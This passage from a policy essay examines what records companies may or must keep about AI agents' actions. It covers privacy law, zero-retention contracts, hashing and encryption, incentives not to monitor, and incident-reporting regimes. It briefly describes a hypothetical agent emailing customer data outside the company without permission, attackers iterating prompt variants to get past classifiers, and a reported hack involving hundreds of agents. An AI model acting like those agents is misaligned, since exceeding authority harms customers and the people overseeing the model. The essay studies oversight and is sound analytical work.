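A legislature could try to avoid these judgements by requiring companies to keep everything for a while. The EU did this for telephone and internet records in 2006. Its Data Retention Directive made telecoms companies keep records for between six months and two years, showing who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long, but not what they said. A campaign group in Ireland and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the rules, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on their challenges in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

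The Court of Justice of the European Union declared the whole Directive invalid because it lacked limits, though the judges accepted that the data was valuable for fighting serious crime. The Directive affected practically the entire European population, including people with no connection to any crime and people whose communications were subject to professional secrecy. It set no objective test for who could see the data, and it didn't require a court or independent body to approve access first. It also required every category of data to be kept for at least six months, regardless of how useful it was.

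The ruling doesn't directly govern the retailer's log, because it concerned a law that made companies store data for the authorities. But it would be a serious obstacle to a law requiring every operator of an AI agent to store every prompt in case an investigator wanted it. The Court found that the Directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it excluded the content of communications, and prompts are content. The AI Act's own logging duty looks safer, since it covers only high-risk systems and ties the logged events to stated purposes.

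Retention with limits can be lawful. The Court criticised the Directive for not confining storage to a particular period, area or group of people, and in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it allowed general retention for a limited time in response to a serious threat to national security. An oversight system could limit retention in a similar way by keeping full content only for runs the monitor flags and a brief entry for every other run, but a leak the monitor misses would then get only the brief entry.

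In an October 2021 recommendation, France's data-protection authority, the CNIL (2021), advised organisations to keep activity logs for between six months and a year. It also advised them not to copy the data the system handles into the log, to store the log separately where software can add entries but not overwrite them, and to give access only to people who strictly need it. The draft version made an exception for legal obligations, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In later guidance on filtering employees' web traffic, summarised on Mondaq, the CNIL repeated the range and asked for a specific justification for anything longer. It also advised against keeping the content of web requests unless the filter finds something malicious in them.

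The CNIL's range starts at six months, which is also the AI Act's minimum, so a company can satisfy both. A company would have a specific justification for keeping one entry longer if, for example, the instruction it records were still in an agent's memory after a year.

### Content with rules of its own

Child sexual abuse material is the most difficult case, because US law makes possessing it a crime and also requires some companies to preserve it. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, an online service provider that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. The provider must then preserve what it reported for one year (90 days before Congress extended the period in 2024), in a secure place with limited staff access. If OpenAI's classifier flags an uploaded image as potential abuse material, OpenAI keeps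 the image for manual review, even if the customer's contract provides for no retention. A retailer might not count as a provider under the statute, and would then have no similar protection for holding the image. Such a retailer should contact the police or NCMEC at once, follow their instructions and keep the image out of its ordinary log. It may still log that its monitor flagged an image at a certain time, and the report to NCMEC is also a record of the event.

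The rule for the security code on a payment card is simpler. Card companies impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard by contract on businesses that take cards. It forbids them to store the code after the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form, with an exception for card issuers. Minnesota has a similar ban in statute, but elsewhere the rule is mostly contractual. If a customer types the code into a retailer's chat and the system logs every prompt, the retailer may break the rule without anyone noticing. However, the standard also requires businesses to log access to card data, recording the user, the type of event, the time, the outcome, the origin and the data or system affected.

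Whether a monitor may keep an intercepted message depends partly on whose message it is. The US Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of other people's communications, and using or disclosing contents that one knows were intercepted illegally. Under federal law one party's consent is usually enough, so the retailer may record chats with its own agent. California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A monitor that reads an employee's private mailbox, or messages between two strangers, has a much weaker legal basis. The Act's main ban covers the contents of a message and doesn't prevent logging that a message was sent. A separate US statute restricts devices that capture addressing data, with exceptions for service providers and for consent. EU law is stricter and sometimes protects even the fact that a message was sent.

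Legal privilege lets lawyers and clients withhold their confidential communications from the other side in a dispute. Lawyers and clients may keep these communications, but letting others read the log can endanger the privilege. If a law firm's agent drafts advice and the monitor's vendor stores a readable copy, an opponent may argue that the firm gave up the privilege by sharing the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that, for this sort of reason, many regulated businesses wanted their own staff to do any human review of flagged material. Lawyers routinely record that a privileged communication took place. In US federal lawsuits, a party that withholds a privileged document must describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. The resulting list, called a privilege log, is effectively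 a set of minimal entries.

Keeping working instructions for a biological or chemical weapon is more a safety problem than a legal one. US law has no general ban on keeping such text in a log, outside special areas such as nuclear secrets. Britain comes closer, because recording information useful to terrorists is an offence there without a reasonable excuse, though safety monitoring would presumably count as one. Anyone who opens the log could follow the instructions, but investigators need the text to judge whether the model gave real help or plausible nonsense. It is better for a small vetted team to hold a sealed copy, while the ordinary log shows that an agent produced weapons instructions, when it did so, and whether the monitor blocked them.

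### Zero data retention

Many businesses try to avoid these problems through contracts for zero data retention (ZDR), which AI providers offer to approved customers, but providers can still keep some data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers. OpenAI's ZDR covers only certain features and excludes its interface for running agents, which can store an agent's working data until the customer deletes it. Data that an agent sends to an outside tool falls under the tool provider's own policy.

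In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that checking each request separately and then discarding it was no longer enough for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Each looks minor alone, so the company has to store them for a while to see the pattern. Since 9 June it has required 30 days' retention for these models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the requirement applied to business customers too. Anthropic has since exempted some eligible customers while it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets them keep the data in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar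 system, Private Safety Processing.

The main arrangements differ most in what happens to flagged content:

| Arrangement | Ordinary request | Flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Content and classifier outputs for up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect someone from harm |
| OpenAI, ZDR | No content | No content, except images of suspected child abuse |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Content stays in the customer's storage | OpenAI gets the type and severity of the alert; the customer gets the full alert |
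| OpenAI, Safety Retention (imposed on specific customers after written notice) | No change | OpenAI may keep the content and have staff review it |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Content for 30 days | Content for up to two years; classifier scores for up to seven |
| Anthropic, ZDR | Classifier results only | Also content, where needed to obey the law or combat misuse |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Content can stay in the customer's cloud account | Alert goes to the customer's staff |

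Several of these arrangements already separate the event from its content. Anthropic can keep a flagged chat's score for five years after deleting the chat, and OpenAI's new system sends the company an alert with no content.

Such a score would do little to help the retailer's investigators. Suppose the retailer has ZDR and never switched on logging of tool arguments. After the 10:02 email, the provider has no copy of the message that prompted the agent, and the retailer's log shows only that the agent used the email tool. In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that zero retention moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer rather than removing it. A retailer that signs a ZDR contract therefore needs a better log of its own than one that doesn't.

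The contract also affects what a court can reach. The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT's logs did not affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI said it had never held their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether someone suing an AI company could obtain logs from its customers' servers. There is less doubt if the retailer is the defendant, since it holds the logs. The same article points out that a provider's software must still read data that its employees can't see, and that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

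Some ZDR promises may also be false. After Dragos reported its findings, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 of its connections. If a provider secretly logged the retailer's data, the data could leak, and nobody would know to ask for it in a dispute.

### Ways to keep part of a record

A company that can't keep everything has several options short of keeping nothing. The simplest is redaction, which permanently removes the sensitive part. It is the only option that works for a card's security code, because the card industry's rule forbids storing even an encrypted copy. But nobody can later check what the software removed. An automatic filter can miss a name written in an unusual way, or delete the phrase that explained why the agent acted.

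Pseudonyms keep more of the record's value. If the log replaces the outside address with the label R-17, an auditor can still see that both emails went to the same place. (Masking visitors' internet addresses served a similar purpose in the TorrentSpy case.) But other details can reveal who is behind a label. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth together could single out 87% of Americans. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for logs of AI incidents. The entries remain personal data under the GDPR for a company that keeps the list linking labels to people.

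Encryption lets a company keep the content while controlling who can read it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a logging system for agents that can do this. For each action, the system writes a short record with an identifier, a sequence number, the time, the tool's name and a hash of the full content. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so later changes can be detected. The system can encrypt the full content and store it separately. It derives a separate key for each event from a key for the batch, so the operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without exposing the others. The full system added a median of 48 microseconds per event.

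This design fits well with the right to erasure, because the chain links only the short records and the retailer could delete an encrypted attachment without breaking it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If a court compels disclosure of a batch's key, every event in that batch becomes readable, and nothing guarantees that every event reaches the recorder. The retailer could deposit the keys with an outside party, such as a law firm, so that its managers couldn't read the content secretly, but it would then depend on that party not to lose the keys.

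With tiered access, different people can see different amounts. Anthropic says by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains for its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. This limits casual snooping, but the content still exists, so a court can demand it and a hacker who gets past the controls can take it.

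The option that keeps the least data is to store only a hash of the content. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from it. If a copy of the leaked attachment later turned up on a criminal forum, the retailer could compare hashes to confirm that it was the same file. The copy would have to be exact, because changing one character produces a completely different string. If no copy survives, the retailer can't use the hash to find out what the agent sent.

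Hashes protect short values badly. A three-digit security code has only 1,000 possibilities, so a thief could instantly hash them all and find the match. In 2014, New York City released records of about 173 million taxi trips with the taxis' and drivers' licence numbers hashed. The software engineer Vijay Pandurangan noticed how few numbers were possible, hashed every one and recovered the originals. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret value into the calculation, prevents this as long as that value doesn't leak.

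### A minimal entry for the 10:02 email

Combining these methods, the retailer's entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 48211 | A gap in the numbering reveals a missing entry |
| Time | Sent 10:02:14; monitor's review 10:04:05 | Shows the order of events and when the retailer could have known |
| Agent | Customer-service agent; software and model versions | Engineers can test the same version |
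| Run | 7731 | Links this entry to the 10:05 email |
| Action | Email tool, one attachment; outcome: sent | Separates harm from a near miss |
| Recipient | Outside the company; label R-17 | Shows the breach and any repeat, without the address |
| Data | Customer contact records, about 4,000 people; no health or payment data | Indicates how serious the leak is |
| Permission | None on file for sending customer data outside | Shows whether the agent exceeded its authority |
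| Verdict | Monitor version; rule 12; severe | Lets someone check the monitor's work |
| Withheld | Address, attachment, prompting message; reason code P1 (personal data); rule approved by the privacy officer on 3 March | Shows what is missing, why, and who decided |
| Sealed copy | Encrypted store; key with outside law firm; delete after six months unless a hold applies | Tells investigators where to ask, and by when |
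| Fingerprint | Keyed hash of the attachment | Confirms a match if a copy turns up |

The 10:05 entry would have the same run, recipient label and fingerprint, with the outcome "blocked". Someone without access to customer data could then tell that the agent had tried to send the same file to the same recipient twice.

The entry gives the reason for withholding as a fixed code because a model that wrote its own explanation might copy a customer's name into it. The sealed copy matters because the entry doesn't identify the 4,000 people. The GDPR requires the retailer to tell them about the leak if it poses a high risk to them. If the retailer couldn't work out whose records were in the file, it might have to warn every customer.

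### Can the event itself be a secret?

Most of these rules restrict the content a company may keep but still let it record that something happened. There are important exceptions, though, where the company may also need to leave out the event itself.

Sometimes a record that an event happened also reveals the withheld content. Suppose a clinic that treats only HIV uses the same software. The entry "10:02, email to J. Smith, content withheld: health data" discloses Smith's diagnosis about as clearly as the email did. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, which involved this problem on a larger scale, the court found that data about who contacted whom could allow "very precise conclusions" about people's private lives. In *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), a US appeals court let a lawyer withhold a client's name. The lawyer had sent the tax authorities a payment on behalf of anonymous taxpayers, so naming them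 would have revealed that they thought they owed more tax.

An entry can also amount to an accusation. Article 10 of the GDPR allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law authorises it. It is debatable whether a monitor's suspicion counts as such data, but recording "customer attempted fraud" next to a name is risky. Most of the problem is avoided if the entry describes what the agent did, so that someone else can judge the customer's guilt. The clinic's log can likewise record the event under a pseudonym or without mentioning a patient, though in a very small clinic the time alone might identify the patient.

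The law requires companies to record some facts that they must also keep secret. US banks, for example, must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, keep a copy of each report for five years, and not reveal that the report exists. If a bank's AI agent helped file such a report, it would be a mistake to record that in a log the whole IT department can read, but the bank could record it in a restricted log.

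EU communications law provides the most convincing counterexample. The ePrivacy Directive, quoted in *Digital Rights Ireland*, requires member states to prohibit anyone but the users from storing communications "and the related traffic data" without consent, unless a law authorises it. Traffic data includes who sent a message to whom and when, which is what a minimal entry records. If a telecoms company's monitor scanned customers' messages and found a harmful one, even a minimal entry naming the sender and recipient might be unlawful.

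This wouldn't affect the retailer's 10:02 email, because the retailer is a party to its own agent's messages. Companies that record what their own agents do will therefore rarely need to hide that an event took place, even if they have to omit a name or restrict who can read the entry. A company that carries other people's messages may be able to keep only anonymous counts. The Directive allows this because it requires providers to erase or anonymize traffic data once they no longer need it to transmit the message. A count of harmful messages could show a regulator that the monitor was working, but it wouldn't help anyone find the people who received them.

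## Do recording duties tempt companies not to look?

A minimal entry for the 10:02 email would cost the retailer almost nothing and would satisfy privacy law. Its managers might still prefer no entry, because the customers' lawyers could use one against the retailer. They might even prefer no monitor, since a company can't record what it never notices. Whether that preference makes financial sense depends on how the law treats companies that look for harm compared with companies that don't.

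### How a monitor can make a company worse off

US law generally holds a company liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even against its orders. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that a high penalty can discourage a company from policing its staff. Monitoring prevents some wrongs, which lowers the company's expected penalties, but it also produces evidence of the wrongs that still happen, which raises them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, call these the deterrent effect and the liability enhancement effect. If the liability enhancement effect is larger, a company that cares only about its costs won't monitor at all.

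The main example is a securities firm deciding whether to tape its brokers' phone calls. The tapes would discourage fraud, but prosecutors could subpoena them to prove any fraud that still occurred. This happened in the 1980s investigation of the trading firm Princeton Newport, when the government used the firm's own trading records and tapes of its traders' calls.

The same arithmetic applies to the retailer, with invented figures. Suppose that without a monitor its agents cause 100 incidents a year, outsiders discover 10% of them, and each discovered incident brings a $1 million penalty. The retailer then expects to pay $10 million a year. A monitor costs $2 million a year and prevents 40 of the incidents. But regulators and claimants can demand the monitor's log, so they discover 40% of the remaining 60. The retailer then expects to pay $26 million, made up of $24 million in penalties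 and $2 million for the monitor. It therefore expects to save $16 million a year by going without the monitor, while its customers suffer 40 more incidents.

A higher penalty would increase the temptation not to look. At $3 million per discovered incident, the retailer would pay $30 million without the monitor and $74 million with it. At the original $1 million, the monitor would have to prevent more than 80 of the 100 incidents to pay for itself.

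The example leaves out costs that the retailer bears whether or not anyone penalises it. If each incident also cost the retailer more than $400,000 in refunds, repairs and lost business, preventing 40 of them would save it more than $16 million, and it would buy the monitor without any encouragement. The temptation not to look is therefore strongest when the harm falls on outsiders who can't easily trace it to the company. A customer whose address reaches a fraudster a year after the leak, for example, may never connect the fraud with the retailer.

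### Changing the penalties

Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on whether the company monitored, investigated and reported. Suppose a legislature cut penalties by 75% for incidents the company had recorded. The retailer would then pay $8 million with the monitor ($6 million in penalties and $2 million for the monitor itself) and $10 million without it. Alternatively, the legislature could triple the penalty where records are missing. The retailer would then pay $26 million with the monitor and $30 million without it. An adverse inference, or an SEC fine for messages a broker failed to keep, works somewhat like the tripled penalty.

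With the discount, the retailer pays much less than the harm its agents do. If each incident does $1 million of harm, its 60 incidents do $60 million, but it pays only $6 million in penalties. Its prices won't reflect the rest, so it will probably use too many agents. Arlen and Kraakman therefore think that even a company that meets all its duties should pay a penalty for each discovered incident equal to the harm divided by the chance of discovery. For the retailer with a monitor, that is $1 million divided by 40%, or $2.5 million per discovered incident, which adds up to the full $60 million. Without a monitor, the penalty would be $10 million per discovered incident and $100 million in total, so the retailer would still save money by monitoring.

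This solution needs penalties that could bankrupt a small company and a good estimate of how many incidents nobody discovers. Courts would also have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman accept that a badly drawn duty can lead to too much or too little monitoring, but they argue that even a poor one should produce some, whereas ordinary liability may produce none.

### Looking without writing

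An AI oversight system lets the retailer block misconduct without recording it, an option the securities firm hardly has. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder without changing the chance that the company gets caught, from policing measures, which raise that chance. Taping calls is a policing measure because it works largely through the brokers' fear of exposure. A monitor can block the 10:05 email whether or not the agent fears anything, and if it records nothing, it is purely preventive.

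Suppose an unrecorded monitor still prevents 40 incidents, and outsiders still discover only 10% of the rest. The retailer's expected yearly costs would be:

| Rule | No monitor | Monitor without a log | Monitor with a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m penalty in every case | $10m | $8m | $26m |
| 75% discount for recorded incidents | $10m | $8m | $8m |
| Triple penalty where records are missing | $30m | $20m | $26m |
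| Both changes | $30m | $20m | $8m |

Under the ordinary rule, a company pays least if it blocks as much as possible and records nothing. The discount alone only produces a tie, and the tripled penalty alone still leaves the unrecorded monitor cheaper. With these figures, the legislature needs both changes to make the log clearly the best choice.

A monitor that kept no records would probably prevent fewer incidents, because engineers couldn't study what had gone wrong. That might not change the retailer's decision under the ordinary rule. Even if 15 more incidents got through, the retailer would pay $9.5 million, which is still less than it would pay with no monitor. A regulator that gave companies credit simply for having a monitor could therefore reward systems that detect many incidents but record none. It would do better to tie the credit to the entries a monitor records.

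### What silence tells an outsider

Customers, insurers and judges could also pressure a silent company by assuming the worst about it. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why this assumption can be correct.

Imagine that every company that runs AI agents has a complete log, which an auditor could score from 0 (dangerous) to 100 (safe). The scores are evenly spread, and showing the log costs nothing. If customers assumed that a company with a private log was average, they would give it 50. Every company that scored above 50 would then show its log, and those that didn't would average only 25. Companies between 25 and 50 would now gain by showing theirs, which would lower the average of the rest to 12.5. This would continue until only the worst company had nothing to gain by showing its log, so customers can reasonably treat a private log as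 a bad sign.

The argument depends on everyone knowing that the log exists. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that companies can withhold bad news when outsiders can't tell whether they have anything to disclose. Suppose half of the companies have no log, for reasons unrelated to their safety. Customers can't assume the worst about a silent company, because it may be one of these. With the same evenly spread scores, any company whose log would score below about 41 does better by keeping quiet, and customers who reason correctly will rate every silent company at about 41. The dangerous companies gain from this, and the ones that really have no log lose.

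Companies are less able to hide behind a missing log as logs become more common. If 90% of companies had one, the cut-off would fall to about 24, and at 99% it would be about 9. A legal duty to create logs therefore helps even people who never read them, because it makes "we have no record" a rare and suspicious answer. Without such a duty, companies can still hide this way if a court follows *Zupancic*, the body-camera case, and refuses to draw an adverse inference when a record never existed.

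The same reasoning applies within a single log, where a gap in the numbering shows that an entry once existed. Withheld content needs slightly different treatment. If the retailer leaves the attachment out of every entry under a rule it adopted months earlier, its absence from the 10:02 entry isn't evidence of anything wrong with that email. A reader should be much more suspicious if the retailer usually keeps attachments and left out only this one.

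### Why punishing concealment has limits

Heavier penalties for hiding evidence are partly self-defeating. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, points out that a penalty discourages a wrong but also gives those who commit it anyway more reason to hide it. Likewise, a penalty for hiding evidence gives those who still hide it more reason to conceal that they did. If the penalty for missing records tripled, a retailer would have a stronger motive to make it appear that its monitor had never seen the leak.

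Never creating evidence is often the safest way to hide something. Sanchirico reports that lawyers routinely tell clients not to put things in writing. Union Pacific, a railway company facing lawsuits over accidents at crossings, told its claims investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". Courts and prosecutors can rarely punish companies for not creating evidence. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* models people who can avoid detection in several ways, only some of which the law can punish, and finds that deterring those doesn't necessarily reduce avoidance overall. By that logic, strict rules against deleting AI logs could lead some companies to write fewer logs, unless the law also requires them.

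Hiding information also creates problems for a firm, however. People keep records because they forget things and misunderstand each other, so a firm that writes little down works less well. Destroying paper also takes effort. The chip maker Rambus allegedly held a yearly "shred day" with burlap sacks for the staff and, at least once, pizza, beer and champagne. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had dismissed some of the employees who handled its shredding, and by June 2001 its Houston accountants had a large backlog of paper that they should have destroyed under its own policy. A manager may also keep a private set of documents to trade for leniency later. Sanchirico therefore trusts procedures that exploit people's poor memories and the fragility of their conspiracies more than ever larger sanctions.

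AI oversight systems remove some of these obstacles to concealment. A deletion timer runs without staff, never falls behind and makes no private copy that could be used as leverage. But engineers need logs at least as much as managers need notes, because they often can't explain an agent's behaviour without them. A company can also deliberately recreate the safeguard of the manager's private copy by having the mail server, the model's vendor and an outside law firm each hold part of the record. Concealing the 10:02 email would then take the cooperation of all three.

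An earlier article, *Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico 2004), defends the way courts punish the destruction of evidence mostly when a lawsuit is near. Many scholars object that this merely encourages companies to destroy evidence sooner. Sanchirico answers that long before a lawsuit, companies can seldom tell which documents will matter, so they gain little by destroying any particular one.

That defence is less persuasive for a monitor, which rates events by severity within minutes. A company could set it to drop the entries most likely to hurt the company in court, years before anyone sued. A rule that drops only severe events deserves far more suspicion than one that records a 5% sample of all runs, even if it loses much less evidence, because sampling loses favourable and unfavourable evidence alike.

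### A product that keeps less

Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, writes first drafts of police reports from the audio from officers' body cameras. The officer corrects the draft, fills in bracketed gaps, signs a statement that the report is accurate, and copies the text into the department's own records system. The draft disappears when the officer closes the browser tab.

In July 2025 EFF, the civil-liberties group that had opposed the TorrentSpy order, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. At a public discussion of the product, an Axon manager had said that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. This is close to Arlen's argument. The police departments that buy the software would have to hand over a saved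 draft, which would help a defence lawyer show that the AI had misheard something or that the officer had added something.

Draft One's logs showed when an officer had requested a draft or signed the statement, but not which words came from the AI. Finding every report that used Draft One could mean searching each officer's log. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 in about four months of reports, because it required a disclosure sentence in each one and could search for it. When a Colorado department struggled to answer a journalist's request, an Axon employee exported the list for it and said the company tracked the reports internally.

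In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon answered that Draft One mirrors the way police have always written reports, with only the final, approved version surviving, and that an officer must edit and approve every report. This is partly fair, since nobody expects an officer to keep each version of a typed report. EFF's stronger reply is that an officer's own drafts all come from one person, who can be cross-examined about them, whereas a Draft One report mixes the software's text with the officer's. Once the software's draft is deleted, an officer accused of inventing a threat can blame the software.

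California decided the matter by statute. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), sets out its main requirements:

- the report must disclose that AI helped to write it and name the program,
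- the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct,
- the police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report,
- for the same period, they must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it worked from.

The bill also sensibly provides that a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. The defence can see what the AI wrote but can't treat the AI's mistake as the officer's own earlier account, which removes one good reason for not wanting the draft to exist.

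A police officers' association objected that the disclosure would make honest reports look unreliable, that officers could face discipline for innocent record-keeping mistakes, and that the definition of AI might cover a spell-checker. It also complained about the cost, but the legislature's estimate was modest, possibly more than $150,000 across about 600 agencies, or roughly $250 each.

Supporters disagreed about how much Axon would have to change. The state's public defenders thought the police would only need to change the software's settings. EFF thought that either Axon would have to alter the product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. By May 2026, Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) had a section on an "original AI-generated draft retention report", so Axon seems to have added a way to keep drafts. The guide still says that, in one version of the product, the officer's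 working text stays in the browser tab so that reports aren't stored outside the department's own records system. That is a more respectable reason than avoiding disclosure.

SB 524 may still leave a gap. It requires the police to keep the AI's first draft and to identify the recordings it was based on. But an officer can now type or dictate extra details before the AI writes, and the bill analysis mentions no duty to keep these notes. The software works them into the draft. According to the guide, the system doesn't store them, although its audit trail shows that the officer provided some. If an officer types that the suspect reached for his waistband, and nobody says so aloud on the recording, the first draft will include that detail in the AI's prose. A defence lawyer who reads it may not be able to tell whether the AI invented the detail or the officer supplied it.

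### Protection in return for candour

Some regulators have tried the discount side of the bargain for decades, by promising people that what they report or record won't be used against them in certain ways. Four US examples show how much the terms can vary:

| Regime | What it protects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | The reporter's identity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also waives the penalty for a violation if the person reports it within 10 days | No protection for accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or for anyone with an FAA violation in the previous five years |
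| Cockpit voice recorders | The recording. Accident investigators may not publish it, and the FAA may not use it to fine pilots or take away their licences | Investigators publish the relevant parts of a transcript, and a court can order more if a fair trial requires it |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Reports and analyses that hospitals prepare for a registered patient safety organisation | Medical records stay available to patients and courts, as do records that other laws require. A court can also release evidence of a crime |
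| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Audit Policy | The punitive part of a penalty, cut by 75% or 100%, for violations that a company finds, reports within 21 days and corrects | The EPA can still take the profit from the violation. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify |

The aviation reporting system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots didn't trust it because the FAA was also the agency that punished them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the reports. It removes names from the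 reports before analysing them.

The system has since received more than two million reports, many about mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. This is good evidence that people will report their own errors when they trust the recipient and gain something by reporting. It is weaker evidence that the system has made flying safer, because voluntary reports can't be used to measure how often a type of error happens, and the system's effect is hard to separate from everything else that has improved safety.

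Cockpit voice recorders don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but they record pilots at work. Restrictions on the use of the recordings helped make this acceptable. For years the recorders' main weakness was length, because US rules required them to keep only the last two hours. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting. The aircraft flew again before anyone saved the recording, which was overwritten. The recording was also overwritten after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, because nobody switched off the recorder in time. That year Congress required 25-hour recorders and set a 2030 deadline for refitting existing airliners. European rules already required 25 hours on new large aircraft.

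Pilots' unions worried about their members' privacy because longer recordings capture much more talk unrelated to safety. Longer recordings would have been harder to defend if airlines could search them for complaints about management. A company that wants employees to accept fuller logs of their AI agent use could likewise promise not to use the logs for certain purposes.

The evidence from hospitals is mixed. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Most of these hospitals thought its feedback had helped prevent harm, though this was only their own opinion. In 2012 the same office estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff often hadn't realised that they should report that kind of event. Legal protection can't solve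 that problem, but an automatic log of every action could help.

Researchers have tested the EPA's policy more directly. Alexander Pfaff and Sanchirico reported in 2004 that the violations companies disclosed under it were typically minor, and concerned paperwork more often than those EPA inspectors found. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement measures or been offered immunity. In 2011 they found that companies that disclosed violations later improved their compliance. Companies seem to respond best when a regulator offers leniency and has a real chance of catching them, much as the retailer has the strongest reason to keep the log when the legislature combines the discount with the higher penalty. But Pfaff and Sanchirico's result suggests that leniency alone will mostly lead companies to disclose minor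 violations.

### Does protection shield wrongdoers?

But a company could use these schemes to escape responsibility. It might cause a serious leak, report it promptly and pay only a quarter of the fine, while its victims struggle to obtain the evidence. If the protection covered everything the company wrote down about the leak, the company could record facts in order to keep them hidden.

The US schemes deal with this mainly by protecting a report but not the facts behind it. A hospital can keep its analysis of a surgical error confidential, but the patient's chart remains available. A pilot's report to NASA doesn't stop the FAA from learning about the same error from air traffic control. Cockpit recordings are an exception because the protected recording is the original evidence. The law compensates by requiring the relevant words to be published.

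For AI incidents, this suggests treating the log like the patient's chart. The retailer's entries for the two emails would remain available to regulators and courts under the ordinary rules. Its engineers' later analysis of why the agent sent the file could receive some protection, so that they could write frankly that a colleague had ignored a warning. A monitor's verdict is partly a record of an event and partly an analysis of it, so the distinction won't always be clear. It seems safer to count the verdict as part of the log, because the system produces it automatically, without anyone needing a promise of protection, and it may be the only evidence that the retailer could have known.

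A discount on fines also shouldn't reduce the victims' compensation. The EPA's policy reduces the penalty a company owes the government, but doesn't prevent a neighbour from suing over a polluted well. Likewise, the 4,000 customers shouldn't have to pay for the retailer's discount. The discount should also be unavailable for leaks the company intended, repeated leaks it made no effort to fix, and leaks someone else had already reported. These exclusions would make the discount less attractive to the retailer, but without them it could plan on paying a reduced fine for harm it never intended to prevent.

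### When investigators need an invitation

Incentives can also affect people who investigate an incident from outside. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

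In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stand by their substantive conclusions and state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

Their worry was reasonable. A company that invites investigators in and then suffers for what they publish is like the retailer with the $26 million monitor, and other companies will notice. OpenAI had also given them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which a less willing company might have refused. But the footnote doesn't identify the judgement calls, so readers can't tell whether those calls changed the tone of a few sentences or the prominence of a finding.

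US air-accident investigators have less reason to worry about this, because airlines can't refuse them access and a public statute sets the limits on what they may publish. Wijk and colleagues worked under an agreement that let OpenAI redact any non-public information, so much was left to negotiate after they knew their findings. Agreeing on a short, fixed list of what the company may remove before investigators see any data would leave them less to negotiate later.

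## What can investigators establish when records are missing?

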